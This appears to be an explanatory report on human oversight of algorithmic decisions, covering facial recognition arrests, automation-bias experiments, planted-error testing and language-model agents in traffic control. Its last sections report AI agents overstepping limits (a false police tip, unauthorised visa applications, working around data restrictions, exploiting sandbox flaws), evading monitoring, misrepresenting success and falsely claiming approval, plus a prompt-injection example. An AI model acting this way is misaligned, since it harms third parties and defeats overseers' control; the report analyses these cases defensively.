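The settlement gave the police 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or an arrest warrant. Auditors had to record any independent evidence in each case. Police had to notify the prosecutor if the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up. ACLU (2024) notes that prosecutors could pass this information to defence lawyers, who might use it to challenge a conviction.

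A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but couldn't immediately provide a summary. Without the findings, the public can't tell how many other arrests were based on the same kind of evidence as Williams's.

Detroit first tightened its rules in 2019, when it said that a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest, but police made at least one more wrongful arrest after that. In February 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. A ban on relying solely on a match still lets a detective add a line-up and treat it as a second piece of evidence, but the settlement prohibits this.

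### Live alerts in New Orleans

Police in New Orleans received live facial recognition alerts for about two years without the city council's approval. The system belonged to Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It had more than 200 facial recognition cameras, mostly in busy areas such as the French Quarter. When the software found a possible match with its watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) describes officers quickly researching the person, going to the location and trying to make an arrest.

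A 2022 city ordinance required a much slower process. Police had to send a still image to a state centre, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match before the centre returned it, and the department had to report its searches to the council. The examiners did not review the live alerts, and the department's reports to the council did not mention any of the resulting cases. Most of the detailed police records that the Post obtained did not mention facial recognition either, so defendants might never have learned that they could challenge a match.

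The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, had the app alerts turned off in April 2025, and Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) reported the pause in May. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed information to the police by phone, text and email. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reported in December that these tips were continuing and that a proposed ordinance to regulate the arrangement had stalled.

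A person now checks the software's matches before calling an officer, but nobody has published how that check is done. Lagarde also decides who is on the list. Some of the roughly 250 people on it are wanted by the authorities, while others he tracks himself because they appear to be involved in serious crime. A correct match to someone in the second group may give police no grounds for an arrest.

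The city's top prosecutor, Jason Williams, compares a tip from Project NOLA to one from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window. A defence lawyer can ask the neighbour what she saw, but the city's chief public defender says a private organisation does not have to hand over information about its matches, even when that information could be important evidence in court.

A longer watch list also leads the software to flag more innocent people. If it wrongly matches a passer-by with a listed person once in ten million comparisons, a list of 250 people would lead it to flag about one innocent passer-by in 40,000. With 30,000 people, the size of the database Project NOLA described in 2023, it would flag about one in 333.

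### London's claim of no false arrests

In London, police scan the faces of passers-by from vans parked in busy places and approach people who match a watch list. The Washington Post reports that, according to the city, this has led to no false arrests since it began in 2016. An officer who is face to face with someone can check their name or look for a scar. Nobody did this for Williams until after his arrest.

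A police force can make no false arrests and still get false alerts, because officers may stop the wrong person and then let them go. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects that people the software wrongly matches have to prove their innocence in the street.

As with gun detection, the percentage of alerts that are wrong can be much higher than the percentage of scanned faces that trigger a wrong alert. If cameras scan a million faces and ten of their 500 alerts are wrong, only 0.001% of the faces triggered a wrong alert, but 2% of the alerts were wrong.

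### Solved crimes and wrongful arrests

The strongest argument for these tools is that no examiner could look through 49 million photos by hand. The Michigan State Police say a ban would make investigations slower and more expensive and put the public at greater risk. Detroit's police acknowledge problems with the technology but consider it useful for finding suspects.

In a 2024 New Orleans case, facial recognition helped police find a man who had stolen a mobile phone. A detective gave Lagarde pictures of the thief from a city camera. Project NOLA used the thief's clothes to find earlier footage that showed his face more clearly, and facial recognition then suggested a name. The detective found the man on social media and saw that his tattoos matched the thief's, and police obtained a warrant. A few days later, the cameras recognised him in the French Quarter and officers arrested him.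 He pleaded guilty to theft.

The tattoos were better evidence than another face comparison, because a man who merely looks like the thief is unlikely to have the same tattoos. Police already had a warrant when the live alert came, and only needed to find the suspect and confirm his identity.

Project NOLA claims that its cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests between early 2023 and the Post's report. The city's official process, with its two examiners, had helped with only one arrest since October 2022. But Project NOLA has not published a full list of cases, and a police sergeant told the Post that Lagarde sometimes overstates the technology's role. The arrest count also doesn't show how many crimes the cameras helped solve, because some suspects may be innocent and police might have found others without the cameras.

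But the ACLU had counted at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests after false matches in the US when BridgeDetroit reported the figure. This is a minimum because many defendants never learn that police used facial recognition. Neither figure gives an error rate without the total number of arrests that follow a match. Police departments could calculate one if they recorded every search, the evidence they gathered afterwards and the outcome in court.

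### When two people check the same match

For many uses of facial recognition, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act prohibits anyone from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule will apply from December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

The requirement for two checks does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport. EU or national law can also waive it as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where officials are most likely to detain someone because of a match.

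Other parts of the Act still apply to police. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and generally requires a judge or independent authority to approve the use first. After a search of recorded images, police may not make a decision that has harmful legal consequences for someone based on the match alone. Detroit's rule is stricter on this point because even a match combined with a line-up is not enough for an arrest.

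A second examiner adds less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose examiners receive 1,000 candidates who are all the wrong person, and the first examiner accepts 10% of them, or 100. The next table shows how many of those 100 the second examiner also accepts. The percentages are invented.

| How the second examiner works | Share of the first examiner's errors accepted | Wrong candidates approved by both |
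|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated errors | 10% | 10 |
| Works alone, but from the same poor image | 40% | 40 |
| Sees the first examiner's choice | 80% | 80 |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100 |

A police force could record two approvals in all four cases. The Act's introductory text suggests that automatically logging the separate checks may be enough, but a log of two clicks cannot show that the second person looked at the faces before seeing the first person's answer.

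Two people approved Williams's match, but the supervisor received the examiner's chosen photo without the other candidates and so could judge only whether that photo looked right. Detroit's settlement now requires three people to sign, but it doesn't bar the second examiner from knowing the first one's choice. If a supervisor accepted 90% of the 80 errors in the table's third row, 72 would remain after three signatures, compared with ten after two examiners whose errors were unrelated.

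Stricter checking also loses some correct matches. If each examiner recognises the right person 90% of the time, two working independently would both do so 81% of the time. Investigators in New Orleans complained that the state's two-examiner process took too long and often produced no match. Some of those searches may have missed a suspect who was in the database, but no match is the correct result when the suspect isn't there or the image is too poor.

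To make the second check more independent, a police force could give the second examiner the probe image and the full candidate list in random order, with the option of choosing nobody. The second examiner would see the first examiner's choice only after recording their own answer. Staff could also add unannounced test searches with the right person's photo removed, and count how often examiners picked someone anyway.

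Even then, both examiners would be looking at the same cap and shadow. Detroit's rules require examiners to reject images unsuitable for a search, a rule that would probably have stopped the Williams case at the start. When an image is good enough to search but not to identify someone, a third or fourth examiner adds little, and a detective would do better to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

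## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

When a police examiner confirms a face match or an operator approves a detour, nobody present knows for certain whether the recommendation was right. In an experiment, researchers decide which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count the errors that reviewers miss. A city's own records rarely show those errors. Few such experiments took place in a control room, so how useful they are to a city depends on who took part and what they had to check.

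### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

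One group chose without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned these participants that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

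Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the biased AI they favoured men. The biased AI affected who got the job even though participants rejected nearly half of its recommendations, so a high rejection rate does not show that reviewers are judging independently.

EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The results support that, but oversight did reduce the effect of the AI's bias. An employer who automatically followed the biased AI would have chosen its preferred applicant every time, and the participants did not. Their oversight also reduced the fair AI's benefits by about as much.

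In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, a problem many city reviewers share. Otherwise, the task is closer to the work of an official who picks people to inspect from a ranked list than to that of a control-room dispatcher, who has seconds to decide and can question the caller.

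### Hidden faults in an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people overseeing an AI agent that wrote software. The 36 participants, who all knew the programming language Python, each gave the agent six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a fault but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

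Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five.

| Situation | Hidden faults fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First round of tasks | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| Second round, after seeing results from the first | 18 of 35 | 51% |
| Immediately after a visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% |
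| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 | 9% |

The last two rows suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful, but one piece of good work is enough to make them less careful again. An operator who has just rejected an absurd detour might check the next plan carefully, then approve the one after with little checking. This evidence is weak because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of hidden faults before a visible failure as after one.

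Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of traffic, a city should choose reviewers for their knowledge of traffic.

The study also casts doubt on using activity logs as proof of careful review. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a hidden fault, compared with 43% when they missed one. They may have been reading or thinking, so a supervisor who measured diligence by keystrokes could wrongly conclude that a careful reviewer was idle.

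*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) provides further evidence from three real X-ray experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents called "cogs". These percentages include only errors that somebody eventually found. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A traffic operator could make a similar check, for example by noticing that a forecast queue is longer than the road.

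*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone and should supervise it while it works. For a crash, an operator would confirm the agent's diagnosis before the agent designs a detour. The operator would then have to make two decisions about each crash, with less time for each decision.

### Emergency dispatchers and traffic controllers

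The experiment most similar to city work took place in Copenhagen's emergency call centre. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of cases.

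The main comparison covered 654 calls in which the patient had a cardiac arrest and the software detected it. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with an alert on the screen and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups.

The dispatchers' mistake was to disregard correct advice. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed. About 82% of the alerts were false, which may explain their caution, but the trial didn't test this.

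Dispatchers may have been more wary of false alarms than they needed to be. If they had acted on every alert in both halves of the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free, and the decision belongs with the service's managers rather than a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

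*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that ambulance dispatchers relied less on automatic vehicle assignment when an event was more complex. A high acceptance rate for recommendations may therefore come mainly from simple cases. It would give a city little evidence for removing human approval in complex events such as a motorway pile-up.

Morar (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, built a simulated traffic-control task with help from a control centre in Grenoble, France. A computer recommended raising, lowering or keeping the rate at which a traffic light let cars onto a main road. Participants were to accept the recommendation only if it fitted the traffic data and all four panels on the screen referred to the same slip road.

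Three professional controllers judged between 97% and 100% of the 32 cases correctly, as did three of the 16 students. When the recommendation looked right but the panels showed different roads, the other 13 students objected in only about one case in eight. They had checked whether the recommendation followed from the data, but not whether the data came from the right place. New York's reviewers missed a similar fault in the bus-lane fines.

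The controllers' results are encouraging, but the test involved only three controllers and lasted a few minutes, with no phones ringing. It also does not show how they would perform at the end of a shift in which every earlier recommendation had been right.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Estimates of how often people follow wrong machine advice range from a few per cent to well over half. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so the share of wrong advice that people accepted may be higher.

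*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases in an experiment on diagnosing disease from tissue samples. AI improved the participants' performance overall.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were far less accurate when the AI was wrong. The 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the AI was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

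Expertise alone does not explain these differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, whereas many of the others used online workers with little reason to be careful. However, the radiologists were also experts doing their own kind of work, so expertise may not protect city staff from automation bias.

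A more likely explanation is that some advice is easier to check. A Grenoble controller could compare the computer's recommendation with a graph and a simple rule. A radiologist had to interpret the same image that the AI had supposedly interpreted, with no second source to settle a disagreement. By this reasoning, checking a blurry face match is more like reading the mammograms, and checking a proposed speed limit is more like the Grenoble task.

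Older research also offers little evidence that people simply obey machines. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. Civil servants did not, possibly because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them wary.

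In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Asking a person to approve every speed limit on Interstate 24 could therefore lead to worse limits as well as delays in setting them.

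All these results need care when a city applies them. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight consists largely of theory and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Participants also know that someone is studying their decisions, which may make them more attentive than they would be in their everyday work.

### Do oversight rules assume a skill that people lack?

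Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they depend on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people often can't do. Green considers the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. When the tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can shift the blame to the employee who approved its output.

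Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the organisations that designed and bought it. If New York had disciplined the reviewers who approved fines for legally parked cars, it would have punished them for someone else's mistake in setting up the system.

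Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Seattle's requirement that the city council approve many surveillance technologies resembles this second step.

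The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined real decisions rather than an experiment, and found that staff departed from the score more often when it was wrong.

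Unlike the professionals in the EU experiment, the recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) made the outcome fairer. The paper measured gender fairness with a score in which higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. Manual searching scored 0.813, but the results were fairest when recruiters searched after looking at the AI's recommendations.

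Neither example refutes Green's argument, which doesn't depend on reviewers missing every error. Approval is a safeguard only if reviewers catch most of the serious errors, and the hotline study shows only that staff did better than if they had followed every score. The study does suggest that oversight may work when reviewers can check a score against other information. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the hotline staff could look up the correct family history in other records.

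City reviewers vary greatly in how much they know that the software doesn't. An engineer in Escondido might know about a burst water main, but the supervisor who approved the match of Robert Williams saw only the two photos. Requiring human approval in both cases treats the two reviews as the same safeguard, though only the engineer has an independent way to find a mistake.

A city should also avoid moving too much responsibility away from reviewers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. An operator who never has to answer for a decision may have less reason to check it. A fairer division would hold operators responsible for what they could see and had time to check, and managers responsible for the rest.

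### Explanations and confidence figures

Suppliers often offer to explain each recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

In the EU hiring experiment, the screen listed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see that the biased AI was raising men's grades because they were men. They still followed it as often as the fair AI.

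An explanation such as "this detour saves four minutes" gives an operator a reason to agree but no way to check the recommendation. A map of the route with schools, roadworks and closed lanes marked would let them look for problems in a few seconds, even if the software could not explain its choice.

A confidence figure is quicker to read than an explanation, but it doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. If software gives 200 recommendations an accurate confidence figure of 95%, about ten of them will be wrong, and the reviewer can't tell from the figure which ten. The figure can help a city send doubtful cases to a person, but a reviewer who checks less carefully whenever it is high will miss errors in high-confidence recommendations. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well people and AI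 performed together.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, the AI can't influence that judgement. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic agreement. According to *AI Watchdog*, such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people made single decisions. But three such steps failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

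In a second experiment, which used a simulated traffic task, Morar had students answer some cases before the computer gave its recommendation and others afterwards. The order also had no significant effect on how many answers were right. The students were already right about nine times in ten, which left little room for improvement.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research finding that the steps that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. In a control room, an operator would have to design a detour before seeing the software's, which would remove much of the benefit of having the software. Deciding before seeing the recommendation is better suited to face matches, where an examiner can take an hour and where seeing someone else's choice is known to cause errors.

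### Required reasons and limits on workload

Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may not make them more accurate. In Morar's second experiment, the students sometimes had to select a reason from a list as well as an answer. Their median time was 9.5 seconds in those cases and 6.0 seconds in the others. When the computer was right 81% of the time, they also gave slightly fewer correct answers in the cases that required a reason, perhaps because they treated selecting the reason as a separate task.

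A form can do more damage if operators have to fill it out only when they reject a recommendation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Similarly, a tired operator has a reason to approve a detour if approving it takes one click and rejecting it requires writing a paragraph.

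The wording of the request may also matter. Earlier research cited in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* found less over-reliance on AI when people had to consider why it might be wrong. The question "What would make this route unsafe tonight?" directs a reviewer's attention to the road, while choosing "agrees with traffic data" from a menu mostly produces a record.

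Workload limits make sense because nobody can check a video in less time than it takes to watch. Green lists tight schedules and the number of cases among the reasons oversight fails (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). The experimental evidence is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors more severe. There were too few cases of bias to rule out an effect.

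In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who found the fault also needed time to fix it, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped the others find it.

A better display can also give reviewers more time for each case. In Morar's third experiment, 24 people used two versions of a traffic display. Moving the data for each slip road onto the main map cut the median decision time from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds, with no significant change in accuracy. An operator could use the extra four seconds or so to check the camera image.

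None of these remedies works reliably enough for a city to assume it has solved the problem. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a study's recommendation to test the algorithm and its users together, and to observe how people respond both when the technology performs well and when it performs badly.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

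A city can test the people who review recommendations during normal work by adding some it knows to be wrong. Airports use a similar test in baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

Planting errors in a machine's recommendations lets a city test whether reviewers defer to it too much, because the city knows the right decision before the reviewer sees the case. Ordinary records can't provide this check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that nobody can tell whether a reviewer deferred too much without knowing what the right decision was. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias.

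Suppose operators in a control room review 1,000 recommendations in a month, including 40 planted errors, and catch 12 of the errors. Their detection rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two control rooms with this result.

| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Other recommendations rejected | 8 of 960 | 88 of 960 |
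| Override rate | 2% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 30% |

The reviewers in room B appear five times as vigilant as those in room A but are no better at catching the planted errors. Tennessee's standards for Interstate 24 count a low share of changed or ignored suggestions as success, so room A would rate higher under them.

The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors the operators missed. Suppose engineers confirm that six of the eight other recommendations that room A rejected were faulty. If operators also catch 30% of real faults, there were about 20 faulty recommendations (6 ÷ 0.3), and about 14 of them reached the road.

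That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error, such as a detour through a lake, would make any reviewer look better than they are. A city should take its examples from past failures, such as an outdated parking map, a burst main or a radar that shows clear traffic when cars are queuing, and report the results for each type. Room A's 12 catches might consist of nine out of ten impossible routes, three out of ten routes past a school at closing time, and none of 20 cases with an outdated map. More training might help operators catch the school routes. To catch the map errors, they need a current map, and blaming them for missing all 20 would create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

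Forty cases also leave a wide margin of error. With 12 catches, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. With 120 catches out of 400, the range narrows to about 26% to 35%. A small control room would need to collect results over many months and could not fairly compare two operators from ten cases each.

The number of planted errors can change how people behave. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and reviewers who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is nearly always right. A city that plants too many errors could therefore overestimate how well its staff catch them on a normal day. Telling operators immediately when they have missed a planted error might help keep them alert, but the coding experiment suggests the effect could wear off quickly.

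A test that plants wrong recommendations to see whether operators catch them must not cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If an operator approves a planted detour, separate software has to stop it from reaching the road signs, and engineers should test that safeguard before the experiment starts. Emergency dispatch needs more caution, because a false alert could take a dispatcher away from a real caller. Using recorded calls in a training session is safer, though staff who know they are in training may check more carefully than usual.

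Testing operators with planted errors would also produce the evidence that Green wants from agencies before they adopt an algorithm. A city could require operators to catch a minimum share of each type of error during a trial in which the software only makes recommendations. If operators catch only three in ten unsafe detours, even with a better map and more time, their approval is a weak reason to connect the software to the signs. The city would do better to have engineers approve routes in advance and prevent the software from using any others.

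## Language-model agents with access to city systems

A language-model agent can take many more kinds of action than the speed-limit controller on Interstate 24, which can only choose among five speed limits. If asked to keep traffic moving after a crash, the agent might check the cameras, look up a bus timetable, draft a detour, email the hospital and change the traffic lights, in an order that nobody planned. Engineers can't approve every possible sequence in advance, but they can decide what the agent can do at each step.

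### What a tool lets the agent do

A language model produces only text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs for it. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a request such as "read detector 14" or "set junction 9 to plan 3". A separate program runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or a limit stops it. The program can also block requests, so a city can enforce permissions in that program.

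| Tool | What a mistaken request can do |
|---|---|
| Read detectors and cameras | Mislead the agent's next step, or expose private footage |
| Save a draft for staff | Put a bad plan in front of an operator |
| Send an e-mail | Lead another organisation to act |
| Change a signal or sign | Affect the road at once |

Sending an e-mail is an action, even if the text only makes a suggestion. An agent that e-mails a neighbouring city to ask it to retime its lights doesn't change any signals itself, but the engineer who receives the message may take it for a colleague's considered request, and the agent can't take the message back once someone has read it.

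The agent also writes the argument for its own plan. San Diego's software used a simulation to score each response plan, and operators could at least compare that score with the previous one. A language model can write a fluent paragraph in favour of a detour without mentioning that the route passes a school.

Language-model agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text from outside influences what the agent does. The model receives both the operator's request and a resident's complaint as text. If the complaint includes the sentence "the council has already agreed to close this street", the model may treat it as a fact or even as an instruction. A conventional signal controller can receive a false sensor reading, but it cannot be manipulated through written language.

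### Traffic centres: mostly questions and drafts

In June 2025, 43 practitioners from 28 US traffic agencies met online for half a day to discuss current and possible uses of AI, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025). The report is from the National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), which supports the agencies that run US roads. Twenty transportation agencies and national partner organisations met for a two-day follow-up in Sacramento in May 2026. NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* describes a shift from whether agencies should use AI to how they set it up, pay for it, contract for it, govern it and staff it. Agencies that are still working out who governs a system are unlikely to have given it many controls.

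The California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026) describes two generative AI platforms that the host, Caltrans, had in daily use by then. Traffic Mobility Insights, launched in August 2025, lets engineers query seven statewide traffic systems and nearly 1,500 policy documents in plain English. It also predicts where congestion will form and can generate evacuation routes that take account of closed bridges. In Road Safety Insights, launched that November, one program coordinates several specialised agents that interpret an engineer's question, fetch data from more than 30 sources, produce findings and map the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. The platform produces a draft investigation with suggested safety measures.

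None of the functions described changes a sign or a signal, and Caltrans says staff review every output before it informs a decision. Both platforms therefore only make recommendations, although lives may depend on a recommended evacuation route.

The document is an award nomination, so its figures call for caution. In two weeks, nearly 60 engineers generated 560 drafts. Each draft used to take 20 to 30 hours to compile, so the nomination reports 11,200 to 16,800 hours of manual work avoided. But 60 people working 40 hours a week have only 4,800 hours in two weeks, so they could not have compiled most of the drafts by hand in that time. Some of the drafts were probably trials by people exploring a new tool. The use in all 12 districts is good evidence of a real deployment, but Caltrans does not report how long the engineers spent on review or how many errors they found, so it is unclear how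 carefully they checked the drafts.

The agents in Shanghai and in Beijing's Chaoyang district set traffic signals themselves, but most public information about them comes from Shanghai's traffic police and Chaoyang's supplier.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, while Anthropic was testing its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

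The police website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to police. The department learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic got in touch.

The incident took up no detective's time, but it shows how an agent can do something serious without breaking any obvious rule. The task involved using web pages, and the agent had a tool that could submit the form it found on one of them. The model should have recognised that it should not send an example submission to a murder inquiry. The people who set up the test had also connected the agent to real websites, where example submissions reach real recipients.

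A clearer instruction might have prevented the false tip, but other cases in the same disclosure show why a city shouldn't rely on clear instructions. Fortune reports that a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data it was not cleared to have. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A traffic agent with the same tendency might look for another way to divert cars after its proposed detour was refused.

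Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. It has no evident reason to exaggerate its own models' faults, but outsiders can't work out how common such cases are because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company didn't say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of test runs were affected. More cases have emerged since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests had produced 20 visa applications on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The government hadn't processed any of the applications when they came to light.

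Philadelphia received a message from someone else's agent, as could any city with an online form. This time the spam filter caught it. If a city used its own agent to read tips and alert patrols, an outside agent could invent a report and the city's agent could act on it before any person had read it.

### Why telling an agent to ask first is not enough

A model will usually follow an instruction such as "Ask before you close a road", but nothing stops the closure if it doesn't. Permissions limit what the agent can do regardless of what the model writes, so if the agent's account can't send commands to the signs, the agent can't change them.

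The best figures on how agents treat approval come from programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

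These shares are small, and they may not carry over to traffic because coding sessions are often long and their agents have wide permissions. But if an agent in a busy control room handled 30 incidents a day and 2% of them went wrong in one of these ways, the city would have about four such cases a week.

The false claims of approval matter most for a city. If the software that controls the signs accepts the agent's claim that the duty manager agreed, a false claim has the same effect as a real approval. The software therefore has to look up the approval itself, in a record that the agent can't write to.

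Anthropic has also moved some control out of the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect. It checks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access, blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October disclosure, the company also cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works reliably. Rijo reports that the new tooling blocked every case Anthropic had described. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

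A barrier outside the model can also have flaws. When Anthropic searched its recent evaluations, it found that staff had set up some sandboxes, which are closed environments for running tests, incorrectly and that models had made use of the mistakes. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox. A city that believes its agent has read-only access should test this by trying to change a signal from the agent's account before the agent goes live and after every software update.

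### How often people click "approve"

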